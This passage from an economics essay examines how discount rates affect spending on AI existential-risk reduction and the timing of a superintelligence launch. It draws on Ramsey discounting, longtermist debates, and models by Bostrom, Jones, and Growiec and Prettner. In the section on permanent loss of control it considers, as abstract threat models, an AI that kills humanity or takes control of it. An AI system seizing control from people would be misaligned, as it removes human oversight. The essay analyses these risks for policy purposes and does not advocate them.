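The Ramsey formula is for valuing one extra dollar for people whose consumption otherwise follows its expected path. Extinction is a far larger change, so a critic could say the formula doesn't apply. The value of a statistical life (VSL) has the same weakness, and the Department of Transportation warns against using a constant VSL for substantially larger risks.

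This objection gives little reason to restore growth discounting. The derivation uses future money only because agencies do, and u'(c_t) cancels whatever its value. The calculation can omit future money. A programme that cuts the probability of catastrophe by Δp raises expected wellbeing by Δp times the wellbeing that the catastrophe would destroy, however large that is. Dividing by u'(c_0) converts this gain into today's money, and the conversion is accurate if the payment is a small part of people's income.

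The last step goes wrong when the payment is large. In Jones's baseline case, AI poses a 1% risk of extinction over about ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. A simplified formula gives optimal spending of 40% of GDP, but it assumes, among other things, that an extra dollar stays equally valuable however much people give up. Solving the model without those simplifications gives 15.8%. When the risk is half as large, the two answers are much closer, at about 10% and 8.3%. The small-change objection therefore greatly affects how much to spend, but has little bearing on whether growth shrinks the value of lives.

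It is also uncertain whether u is right. Growiec and Prettner note that their model uses one number both for how people spread consumption over time and for how willing humanity is to risk extinction. They see no clear reason why these should match, and urge caution about their own results. If u is wrong, the estimate of how bad extinction would be is also wrong, but that is no reason to discount the loss for growth.

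### Growth that the catastrophe prevents

The discount factor for a given date depends on growth before that date. An AI that killed everyone soon after becoming powerful would leave little time for fast growth. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year for eight years and 10% a year for two, and then the catastrophe happens. Money at that date keeps 0.44 of its value, compared with 0.12 after a full decade of 10% growth. Under the agencies' method with an elasticity of 1, a life keeps 0.63 of its value instead of 0.33.

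People killed in the catastrophe would never benefit from later growth, so an analyst should not use that growth to discount their deaths. If a programme prevented the catastrophe, its benefits would include the years those people lived during the boom, when they would be much richer. But growth discounting cancels for each of those years as well. In the standard model, later growth can only add to what they would lose in the catastrophe.

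### Losses of money

Growth discounting still applies to losses of wealth. If an AI-driven cyberattack ten years from now destroyed $1 trillion but killed nobody, preventing it would be worth about $610 billion today under ordinary growth and $120 billion under fast growth. The fast-growth figure is lower because people would be nearly three times as rich as today and could bear the loss more easily. Expecting an AI boom is therefore a reason to care less about future financial damage from AI, relative to deaths.

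But the Ramsey formula understates the harm from very large financial losses. When η is 2, losing a fraction x of consumption does 1/(1 − x) times as much harm as the formula implies. The difference is trivial for a 1% loss, but the true harm is twice the formula's figure if people lose half their consumption, and ten times if they lose 90%.

If AI permanently removed human control but left people alive and rich, the calculated loss would be small under either method, because the model's utility function, u(c), depends only on consumption and not on who is in charge.

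## How long a future is lost, and whether the danger itself shortens it

The calculations so far have mostly concerned the delay between paying for safety and the date of the catastrophe. But discounting also affects the weight given to the years people would have lived after that date. If advanced AI arrives soon, that shortens the delay but not the future that a catastrophe would cut off.

Suppose that everyone dies in T years, and that people would otherwise have gone on living for another n years. At a rate of pure time preference ρ, the loss per head of population is

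loss = e^(−ρT) × (1 − e^(−ρn)) / ρ

The factor e^(−ρT) accounts for the delay. The rest of the formula adds up the n lost years, giving each slightly less weight than the one before. If the future has no end, this sum is 1/ρ. The growth rate doesn't appear because growth discounting cancels when the loss is lives rather than money.

The table leaves out the delay before the catastrophe. It compares the loss to people alive at that time, assuming each would have lived another 40 years, with the loss over an endless future in which the population stays constant. It is a simplified illustration, not a published estimate.

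| Pure time preference (ρ) | Discounted years lost by people alive at the time | Discounted years lost over an endless future | Share of the loss that falls on people alive at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | infinite | effectively none |
| 0.1% | 39 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 1% | 33 | 100 | 33% |
| 3% | 23 | 33 | 70% |
| 7% | 13 | 14 | 94% |

The bottom row applies the White House's higher rate, 7%, to years of life, though few people would defend a pure time preference that high. At that rate, half the value of even an endless future falls within its first ten years, so people alive when catastrophe strikes bear nearly the whole loss. At 1%, half the value falls within the first 69 years.

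Lowering ρ from 1% to 0.1% raises the ten-year delay factor only from 0.90 to 0.99, and the loss to people alive at the time only from 33 years to 39. But it makes the loss over an endless future ten times as large. Short AI timelines therefore limit the effect of discounting over the delay, but not its effect on the value of later generations.

Someone who accepts a low ρ doesn't have to accept the larger figures. They could set ρ at zero but count only 40 years, because they believe that never being born harms nobody.

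### How far to go beyond saving the living

If a measure saves enough living people to justify its cost, counting later generations as well can only strengthen the case for it. The value of the far future then affects how much more to spend, but not whether to act.

Suppose the lives of people alive at the time justify paying up to $20 billion for a given cut in risk. This figure stays the same at every value of ρ, since the value of a statistical life comes from what people actually pay for safety. Counting later generations in full raises the limit to about $21 billion when ρ is 7%, $29 billion at 3%, $61 billion at 1% and $510 billion at 0.1%.

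A measure that achieves this cut for $15 billion passes at every rate. One that costs $50 billion fails if only the living count. If later generations count too, it passes only if ρ is below about 1.3%. So premise 4, that disputes over discount rates do not decide whether to act, holds only for the cheaper measure.

### The overshoot argument

If ρ is zero and later generations count in full, there is no limit. Shulman and Thornley say that the longtermist argument "overshoots" for this reason, and they think a government that followed it would impose heavy burdens in practice as well as in principle. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay out of fields that carry even a very small existential risk. It could build self-sustaining colonies, perhaps far underground, whose residents would live permanently cut off and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise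 taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. They call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and sustain it.

They also expect it to add little safety, because they think the most promising ways to reduce existential risk already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and further measures partly duplicate them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance of existential catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a detection network would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk. Once the network exists, safer research removes only a quarter of a point.

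This example shows how returns can diminish, but its numbers are invented. The claim that the remaining measures are much less effective is a judgment about particular measures, and it seems less certain for AI than for pandemics. Much of the downside of slowing a dangerous technology is the loss of its benefits, so a slowdown could fail a cost-benefit test even if it removed a lot of risk.

The length of the future can also change which danger matters most. On Ord's figures, the chance this century is 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, and 0.1% for a nuclear war that permanently destroys humanity's potential. If an AI catastrophe and a full-scale nuclear war would kill the same number of people, AI is twice as great a danger to people alive at the time and 100 times as great a danger to humanity's long-term future.

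Shulman and Thornley do allow longtermism some influence on public spending. They use the term "pure longtermist goods" for things that would do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge, a well-equipped shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. A refuge would save only a small share of the population, so it does badly in a calculation that counts only the living. But living people may be willing to pay for it on moral grounds, and Shulman and Thornley think cost-benefit analysis should include that willingness. The US Department of Justice set some precedent for this when it counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to people who do.

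If Americans paid an average of $5 a year each, the budget for refuges would be $1.65 billion a year. The $5 is illustrative rather than a survey result, but Shulman and Thornley cite evidence that public opinion could change. In a 2019 survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. That rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Paying for refuges this way also spares officials from having to choose a value of ρ for the next thousand years.

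Ord disagrees that longtermism requires too much of people alive today. He argues that people can matter equally no matter when they live, even if today's generation doesn't owe future generations unlimited sacrifice. Most people already believe that everyone matters equally regardless of race or birthplace, but they don't conclude that a government may demand any sacrifice, however large, from some people to produce larger benefits for others. Someone could also think extinction especially bad for reasons unrelated to the number of future lives, such as a duty not to be the generation that breaks a chain of 10,000 generations.

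Ord also points out that his own proposals are modest. He estimated in *The Precipice* that the world spends less than 0.001% of its income on existential risks, and proposed raising this at least a hundredfold, with 1% as a possible longer-term goal. He compared the 1% goal with Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion, which he put at 2% of a year's American GDP. But their sum covers ten years, so it comes to about 0.2% a year, a fifth of Ord's goal.

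Shulman and Thornley answer that they meant only the argument from the enormous number of future lives. They accept that other longtermist arguments don't go too far, but object that a government can't use them to work out how much risk a measure must remove per $1 billion to be worth funding. A finance ministry needs that number, and a duty to earlier generations doesn't supply it.

Ord seems right that longtermists can consistently accept limits, and Shulman and Thornley seem right that ministries need a threshold. A modest pure time preference would provide one. With ρ at 1% and a constant population, counting every later generation only triples what a government should pay, which is far short of extreme sacrifice. The required sacrifice becomes extreme when ρ is very close to zero or the future population is vastly larger than today's. Many longtermists hold both views, so the objection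 applies to them unless they accept limits of the kind Ord describes.

### Comparisons that come out the same at any rate

Toby Ord's *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024) examines choices that don't depend on ρ. In the simplest case, two programmes cost the same and reduce the chance of the same catastrophe on the same date. The programme that reduces it more is better at every discount rate.

The rate also doesn't affect how two losses compare when one is the same fraction of the other in every year. Suppose AI permanently lowered everyone's wellbeing by a tenth, starting when it might otherwise have killed them. Each year's loss would be a tenth of the loss from extinction. Discounting shrinks both by the same proportion, so the total loss is a tenth as bad as extinction whether ρ is 0 or 7%, and whether or not later generations count. A government choosing between work against extinction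 and work against that milder outcome could therefore ignore ρ.

It would need ρ to compare either kind of work with its cost, because taxpayers pay today and the losses are spread over many years.

### Permanent loss of control

Premise 3, that the lives of people now alive are enough to justify large spending, is weakest if AI permanently takes control but kills few people. Such a takeover falls below Shulman and Thornley's threshold of 5 billion deaths, so their calculation includes no benefit from preventing it.

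How much people alive today would lose in an AI takeover depends on how they fare afterwards. If the takeover were a tenth as bad for them as Shulman and Thornley's catastrophe, then at a 7% discount rate and a ten-year delay, the $10 billion for AI safety would have to lower its probability by about 1 in 6,500 to break even, instead of 1 in 65,000. That is still only about 1.5% of a 1% risk. The break-even point is the same if the takeover has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of being as deadly as their catastrophe. The present-generation case can therefore hold even if there is considerable doubt about whether AI would kill people.

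It does not hold if the harm comes late. Suppose AI takes control, people live as well as before for 100 years, and the AI then lets humanity die out. Hardly anyone alive at the takeover would lose anything. The discounted loss to later generations, measured from the takeover, is about 900 years per head of population if ρ is 0.1%, 37 years at 1%, less than 2 years at 3%, and about five days at 7%. Only someone who counts later generations and uses a low ρ has much reason to spend money on preventing this outcome.

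Living people might object to losing control even if they and their children stayed comfortable, and would perhaps pay to keep it. An agency could ask them how much they would pay and include that amount in its analysis, as Shulman and Thornley propose for refuges. The present-generation case would then include the loss of control, but it would depend on what people say they value rather than on the well-established practice of counting deaths.

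### Extinction risk as a reason to discount

Even someone with no pure time preference has a reason to count distant benefits for less, because humanity may not survive to enjoy them. If M is the hazard rate for extinction, meaning the chance per year that humanity dies out given that it has survived so far, then the chance of surviving t years is e^(−Mt). Multiplying this by e^(−ρt), the discount factor for pure time preference, gives a combined yearly discount rate of ρ + M.

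The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, discounted future wellbeing by 0.1% a year, solely because humanity might go extinct. Over 30 years this removes only 3% of a benefit, but the effect is much larger over longer periods. The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that if the annual risk stayed at 0.1%, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century, but a 99.3% chance of going extinct within 5,000 years and less than 1 chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. With no discounting beyond this risk, an endless future would be worth 1,000 years instead of an infinite number.

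The danger from AI could make M, the yearly chance of extinction, much higher than 0.1%, and the people most worried about AI would then have the most reason to discount the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that this discounting makes people less willing to invest in preventing extinction. In their model, M is constant, and each person also has a constant yearly chance m of dying from ordinary causes. A purely selfish person discounts at roughly m + M, because it makes no difference to them whether they die alone or with everyone else. Someone who cares equally about their descendants can largely ignore m, because births replace deaths in a stable population, but still discounts at the full M because no births follow extinction.

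For example, suppose ordinary mortality, m, is 1% and people's estimate of extinction risk, M, rises from 0.1% to 1%. A selfish person's discount rate rises from 1.1% to 2%. For someone who cares equally about their descendants, it rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. Growiec and Prettner also consider a "selfish gene" version, in which a child carries half of a parent's genes. Births then make up for only part of ordinary mortality, but extinction risk still counts in full.

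The discount rate depends on what people believe M to be, whatever the true risk is. Growiec and Prettner see a paradox in this, because warning people about extinction could make them more impatient and so less willing to pay for prevention. They suggest this helps explain why the world spends so little on the problem. Their evidence is a mathematical model, not data on how people behave after hearing such warnings.

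### When higher risk makes prevention worth less

We can test how far the paradox goes by assuming a constant hazard M, which makes the expected number of discounted years to come 1/(ρ + M). With ρ at 1%, that is 50 years when M is 1% and about 9 years when M is 10%. The next table shows how many discounted years people gain by permanently lowering M.

| Permanent cut in M | Gain when M starts at 1% | Gain when M starts at 10% |
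| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 percentage points | 2.6 years | 0.08 years |
| Half of the hazard | 16.7 years | 7.6 years |
| Nine-tenths of the hazard | 40.9 years | 40.9 years |
| All of it | 50 years | 91 years |

The paradox holds for small cuts in risk. Cutting the annual risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about one-thirtieth as much in the more dangerous world, because the remaining 9.9% a year would probably kill everyone soon anyway. But a measure that removes more than nine-tenths of the risk is worth more in the more dangerous world.

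The effect is weaker for people who count only their own remaining 40 years, because they already expected to die within decades and have less future to lose. For them, a cut of 0.1 points is worth about 0.5 discounted years when M is 1% and 0.08, about a sixth as much, when M is 10%.

Both levels of M in the table are also very high. A constant 1% a year means a 63% chance of extinction within a century, and 10% a year means near-certain extinction within 50 years. Ord's estimate for AI works out to about 0.1% a year, which still leaves an expected future of 91 discounted years out of a possible 100.

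The paradox does not arise when the danger comes only once, because surviving it secures the whole later future, whereas surviving one year of a permanent 10% hazard only leads to another year at 10%. Suppose the arrival of very powerful AI brings a single risk p of extinction, and humanity is safe for good if it survives. The future after that point is worth (1 − p)/ρ, so with ρ at 1%, each percentage point removed from p gains one discounted year, whether p falls from 10% to 9% or from 90% to 89%. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk is therefore worth more when the risk is high, gaining one year if p was 10% and five years if it was 50%.

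Other dangers would still reduce the gain from lowering p. If a background hazard of 1% a year remained after the arrival of AI, the later future would be worth 50 discounted years rather than 100, and each percentage point cut from p would gain half a year. This reduction in the later future's value does not grow with p.

Growiec and Prettner acknowledge an exception to their argument. If people believed that a particular measure would lower the risk of extinction, they could approve it and lower their estimate of M at the same time, which would make them more patient again. They mention pausing dangerous AI development and funding certain kinds of safety research as possible examples. The table suggests that a small reduction in a large permanent hazard would not be enough to have this effect. For a one-time risk, people need only believe that the measure removes enough risk to justify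 its cost. In either case, an advocate needs to convince people not only that the danger is great but also of Δp, the reduction in probability that the money would buy.

### Thorstad's argument against astronomical value

In a related argument, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, which longtermists often combine with high estimates of the risk. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) starts from a model by Ord in which each century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. If humanity is certain to survive this century, the expected value of this century and everything after it is v/r. That equals the value of 5 centuries when r is 20% and 1,000 centuries when r is 0.1%.

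Now suppose a programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk but changes nothing later. It raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is

f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life regardless of the starting risk, so a fall from 20% to 10% is worth the same as a fall from 2% to 1%. A reduction of fixed size, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 50 years of human life when that risk starts at 2%, but only 5 years when it starts at 20%. Thorstad shows that this problem for pessimists remains even if value grows from century to century, since high risk means that few of the most valuable centuries are likely to arrive.

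*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies the point to a published estimate of the value of biosecurity. In one version of that estimate, spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the risk of biological extinction costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. The cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 when Thorstad assumes a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes and spending that lowers biological risk only in this century. That is far more than the roughly $100 Thorstad gives for the best global health charities, but within the $100,000 that Shulman and Thornley use for a year of healthy life. The correction could therefore change a philanthropist's decision without changing a government's. However, the corrected figures include no pure time preference, so a government that discounted future years would get higher costs.

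Thorstad accepts that reducing risk could still be very valuable if humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by safety. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% per century afterwards, and a programme cuts this century's risk by a tenth. The programme is worth 16 centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries, but only 0.4 centuries if it lasts 20. Thorstad compares this with a person who faces a 20% daily chance of dying. It makes sense for the person to spend heavily on survival if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, survival is so unlikely that the person does better to enjoy the time left.

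Thorstad doubts that safety will come soon enough. Some writers hope that humanity will grow wiser, but he finds their accounts too vague to justify expecting an enormous and permanent fall in risk. Others expect richer societies to spend more on safety, as they sometimes do on reducing pollution. He replies that the worst dangers come from new technology, not consumption, and that safety research can create risks. He sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period by helping to control other threats, because he thinks it raises too many questions to settle in one paper.

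*Extinction risk and longtermism* considers that possibility in reply. It treats superintelligent AI as a transition that humanity either survives or does not, unlike nuclear war, which remains possible every year that the weapons exist. Such AI may also be impossible, in which case the danger never existed. And a benevolent AI that gained a lasting advantage over every rival might permanently suppress other risks. The essay suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, though its author calls this a subjective judgment. The author also concedes that some danger from AI might persist after a successful transition unless a benevolent AI kept its advantage.

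The reply works even if lasting safety is unlikely, because a modest chance of it can account for most of the future's expected value. People who are unsure about the long-run hazard should average the value of the future across the possibilities, and the safer ones make up most of that average because the future lasts much longer in them. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's 0.1% is at least ten times too high. If 0.1% and 0.01% are equally plausible and ρ is zero, the expected future is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500 years. A constant hazard of about 0.018% would give the same result, and that is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. This is a strong answer to Thorstad for longtermists with a ρ of zero.

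With ρ at 1%, the same disagreement between Stern and Ng has little effect. The endless future is worth 91 discounted years under Stern's hazard and 99 under Ng's. Thorstad's argument also does little to weaken the case for protecting people alive today, since a constant 20% risk of extinction per century lowers the value of their remaining 40 years from about 33 discounted years to 32.

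## Deciding when to build advanced AI, where the discount rate changes the answer

The calculations so far cover how much to spend on making AI safer. A government might also be able to delay advanced AI or forbid it. This is a harder choice, because an AI that might kill everyone might instead cure most diseases and greatly lengthen people's lives. Waiting gives researchers time to lower the risk, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime.

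A higher discount rate makes a safety programme look worse, but it can also make launching a dangerous AI look worse, because the launch risks lives now in exchange for extra years of life that mostly come much later. Someone who discounts heavily might therefore want to spend little on AI safety but still want AI delayed.

### Whether to launch at all

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when people should launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, if the only people who count are those now alive. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might be able to stop ageing.

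His simplest model has two inputs. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, everyone's yearly chance of dying stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

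(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Much smaller gains in lifespan would also justify a large risk. If superintelligence raised the average from 40 years to only 60, the limit on x would still be 33%.

Bostrom does not apply discounting to this launch-or-never choice, but his later formulas make it easy to do. If people have a constant yearly chance m of dying and a pure time preference of ρ, their remaining life is worth 1/(m + ρ) discounted years. The highest acceptable risk is then

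1 − (1/1400 + ρ) / (1/40 + ρ)

There is no growth term because the gains and losses are years of life, not money. The last column of the table assumes that each year after the launch is twice as good as a year now.

| Pure time preference (ρ) | Discounted years without superintelligence | Discounted years after a safe launch | Highest acceptable risk | Highest acceptable risk if life is twice as good |
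| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 1% | 29 | 93 | 69% | 85% |
| 1.5% | 25 | 64 | 61% | 80% |
| 3% | 18 | 33 | 44% | 72% |
| 7% | 11 | 14 | 26% | 63% |

At a discount rate of 3%, a life 35 times as long is worth only 1.8 times as much. Someone who thought the launch had a 50% chance of killing everyone would go ahead at 1.5%, the British Treasury's rate for health and life, but not at 3%. For this person, premise 4, that disputes over discount rates do not decide whether to act, is false. It holds for someone who accepts Ord's estimate of 10%, which is below every limit in the table.

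With discounting, the limits would be lower if the model treated ordinary deaths more realistically. Bostrom gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, so his 40-year average includes some very long lives, which lose a lot of value to discounting. If everyone had exactly 40 years left, the limit would still be 97% without discounting, but it would fall from 44% to about 29% at a 3% discount rate, and from 26% to about 5% at 7%, where even a 10% risk would be too high. If remaining lives were spread evenly between 0 and 80 years, the limits would be about 36% at 3% and 17% at 7%.

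### How long to wait

Most people who want to delay AI hope it will be safer later. Bostrom's timing model allows for this by letting the risk fall over time. If launching today would kill everyone with probability p₀, launching after t years would do so with probability p₀e^(−rt), where r measures how fast safety improves. If researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105.

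Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful one (1/1400). The expected number of discounted years for someone alive today is

E(t) = [1 − e^(−(m₀+ρ)t)] / (m₀ + ρ) + e^(−(m₀+ρ)t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / (m₁ + ρ)

The first term covers the years before the launch. The second covers the years after it, reduced by the chance of dying during the wait, by discounting, and by the chance that the launch itself is fatal. E(t) is highest when

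t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + ρ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. Otherwise people should wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r). A higher ρ lowers the acceptable risk and lengthens the wait. For example, suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. With ρ at zero, people should launch when it reaches about 19%, after 9.4 years. With ρ at 3%, they should wait until it reaches 15%, after 11.3 years.

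The next table lists some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for the case where life after the launch is longer but no better.

| Risk if launched today | Share of remaining risk removed each year | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 1.7 years | 2.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.0 years |
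| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 1% | launch now | 3 years | 29 years | 56 years |
| 50% | none | launch now | launch now | never | never |

The discount rate, ρ, barely matters when safety improves quickly, because waiting a few years removes most of the risk. It matters most when safety improves slowly. At 1% progress a year, raising ρ from zero to 3% changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years, by which time about half the people now alive would have died in the model. Some of Bostrom's other cases give waits of hundreds of years, which in effect means never launching, since the model counts only people now alive.

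Safety work is also unlikely to progress steadily. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. They would soon solve the easiest problems, and progress would slow again. With this pattern, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, people alive today do best if developers also speed up the work before the pause to reach this productive period sooner.

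All these waits assume a constant discount rate. Bostrom notes that people often discount the next few moments far more steeply than later ones, as when a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water. Decision-makers who discount this way could postpone a launch each time the date arrived, even if they had sincerely planned to go ahead.

### When a higher rate brings the launch forward

If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting also creates a reason to launch sooner, because impatient people don't want to wait for the better life. Bostrom finds that this reason can outweigh the reason to wait, in which case a higher ρ shortens the delay.

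Someone so impatient that only the present moment matters would ignore how long they might live and compare life now with a chance of an immediately better life. They would accept any risk below 50% if life would be twice as good, but no risk if it would be no better. As the discount rate ρ rises, the highest risk anyone should accept when launching moves towards the level this person would accept, so it can rise or fall depending on where it started.

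The table below uses Bostrom's formula, assuming life is twice as good after the launch. In the first case, the risk starts at 50% and researchers remove 10% of what remains each year. In the second, it starts at 80% and they remove 1% of what remains each year.

| ρ | Launch when risk reaches (10% progress) | Wait from 50% | Launch when risk reaches (1% progress) | Wait from 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
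| 0 | 19% | 9.2 years | 70% | 12.9 years |
| 1.5% | 22% | 7.7 years | 64% | 21.9 years |
| 3% | 25% | 6.7 years | 61% | 27.1 years |
| 5% | 28% | 5.7 years | 58% | 31.4 years |

Raising ρ moves the risk a person will accept at launch toward 50%. With faster progress, a patient person waits until the risk falls to 19%, so a higher ρ raises the acceptable risk and makes the launch earlier. With slow progress, even a patient person launches at a risk of 70%, so a higher ρ lowers the acceptable risk and makes the launch later.

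Bostrom attributes the reversal to a large enough difference in quality of life, but the speed of safety progress matters just as much. If life after the launch is Q times as good, his formula implies that a higher ρ brings the launch forward when

r × (Q − 1) > m₀ − m₁

The right-hand side is about 0.024. At 10% progress a year, life has to be only about 23% better for the effect to reverse, but at 1% it has to be about 3.4 times as good.

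If medicine stopped ageing before anyone launched a superintelligence, m₀ would equal m₁. By the condition above, any improvement in life after the launch would then be enough to make impatient people want it sooner. Bostrom finds that people with a low discount rate would be willing to wait a long time for AI to become safe, since few people would die during the wait.

Whether a high discount rate makes a government more cautious about AI depends on how good the government expects life with AI to be and how fast it expects the danger to shrink.

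### When the gain is growth instead of longer life

Many economists expect AI to make people richer but are less sure that it would let them live for centuries. How much good the extra money would do depends on η, the curvature of utility.

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), first released as a 2023 working paper, examines this trade-off. In Bostrom's summary, a planner who wants to maximise total wellbeing chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best duration depends heavily on η.

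A simplified version of the choice shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The planner can switch it off at any time, which ends the risk and holds consumption at its current level. The planner should do so when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% chance of losing it then cancels out the benefit of 10% more consumption.

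If a year of life starts out worth five times consumption, as in the earlier example, the results are:

- With η at 1, the planner runs the AI for 50 years, makes people about 150 times richer, and accepts a 39% chance of extinction along the way.
- With η at 2, the planner stops after six years, when people are 83% richer, and accepts a risk of about 6%.

These figures are illustrative and not Jones's own. In this simplified version, ρ makes no difference. The extra consumption and the possible loss of life both last for the entire future, so discounting shrinks them by the same proportion.

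Jones also found that the planner should accept much more risk if AI lowers ordinary death rates too. A rich person may get little from another dollar but still wants another year of life. Longer lives therefore don't have the same diminishing returns as extra money, which is why Bostrom's limits are so high.

Growiec and Prettner compare an economy growing at 1.75% a year without AI in charge with one growing at 5% to 40% a year after AI takes over the main decisions. Their planner also maximises wellbeing and faces two kinds of danger. In one, extinction is certain but comes only after some years. In the other, there is some chance that everyone dies immediately; otherwise, fast growth continues safely for ever. The table gives their results for 30% growth.

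| η | Earliest acceptable extinction, ρ = 1% | Earliest acceptable extinction, ρ = 3% | Highest acceptable immediate risk, ρ = 1% | Highest acceptable immediate risk, ρ = 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85 years | 42 years | 69% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 613 years | 196 years | 0.22% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 1,186 years | 379 years | 0.0007% | 0.0012% |

Even a planner who cares about everyone can choose certain extinction if ρ is positive. With ρ at zero, this planner never would, because an endless future has infinite value and one that ends has only finite value. Any positive ρ makes the endless future's value finite, so enough wellbeing before extinction can outweigh the wellbeing lost afterward. With ρ at 3%, the years after year 42 carry only about 28% of the total weight. By then, 30% growth would have made people about 300,000 times richer, and with η at 1 their wellbeing would still be rising,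 so the planner accepts extinction at that date. With η at 1.5, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, so there is less to gain from growth, and extinction has to be much further off for the planner to accept it.

More patient planners demand a later extinction date in every row, but the immediate risk they accept can be higher or lower depending on η. With η at 1, the benefits of fast growth keep increasing, so more patient planners accept a higher risk to get them. With η at 1.5, utility has a ceiling that people in the slower economy eventually get close to as well. AI only gets them there sooner, while extinction eliminates everything afterwards, so more patient planners accept less risk.

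Growiec and Prettner prefer values of η above 1, and conclude that society should accept almost no risk of extinction in exchange for growth. (Their text gives the limit for η at 1.5 and ρ at 3% as 0.0028%, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

These tiny limits depend on an implausibly high value of life. The planner's utility is zero at bare subsistence, and the results are consistent with starting consumption about 47,000 times that level. With η at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption. Official values of a statistical life imply a ratio much closer to five or ten. If a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption, the highest acceptable immediate risk at a ρ of 3% becomes about 63% with η at 1, 18% with η at 1.5 and 9% with η at 2. The value of η still makes a big difference, but a planner with an η of 1.5 or 2 would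 no longer reject nearly every gamble. With η at 1.5, lowering ρ to 1% would reduce the limit from 18% to 14%.

That would put the limits for faster growth in the range where people disagree about the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 5% would accept the gamble under all three values of η, but someone who puts it at 15% would reject it if η is 2. Neither calculation includes the option of waiting for a safer AI, which might be better than both of the others.

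### Who counts and who decides

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström attacked Bostrom's paper as an argument for reckless acceleration, pointing out that it recommends immediate launch in some cases even when the chance of killing everyone is 95%. That is the model's result without discounting when safety work achieves nothing. With a ρ of 1.5% or more, the result in the same case is never to launch. But discounting doesn't answer Häggström's main objections, which are about whose interests Bostrom counts and who gets to choose.

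Bostrom's model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, so it gives no weight to the concern that Häggström and many other people have for them. One commenter in the online discussion of the paper also objected that the model ignores things people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand.

Whether later generations count can matter more than the discount rate. Suppose that the population stays the same size with or without superintelligence, that each new person counts as much as the one they replace, and that nothing else threatens extinction. Longer lives then add nothing to the total, because other people would otherwise have lived those years. If life after the launch is no better, the highest acceptable risk is zero, whatever ρ is. If life is twice as good, the limit is 50%. When Bostrom counted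 only people now alive, the limits for these two cases were 44% and 72% at a ρ of 3%. The limits of zero and 50% would be higher if a superintelligence also protected humanity from other dangers, as Bostrom thinks it might.

In the discussion, Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral perspective and didn't claim it was the right one overall. He thought it could be part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implied was worthwhile. He also addressed people's concern for their families, arguing that parents who want more time for their children are balanced by children who want their parents to live long enough to benefit. This is a reasonable answer about relatives who are alive now, but it doesn't cover people who want humanity to continue after they and their families are gone. Bostrom left that question for later work.

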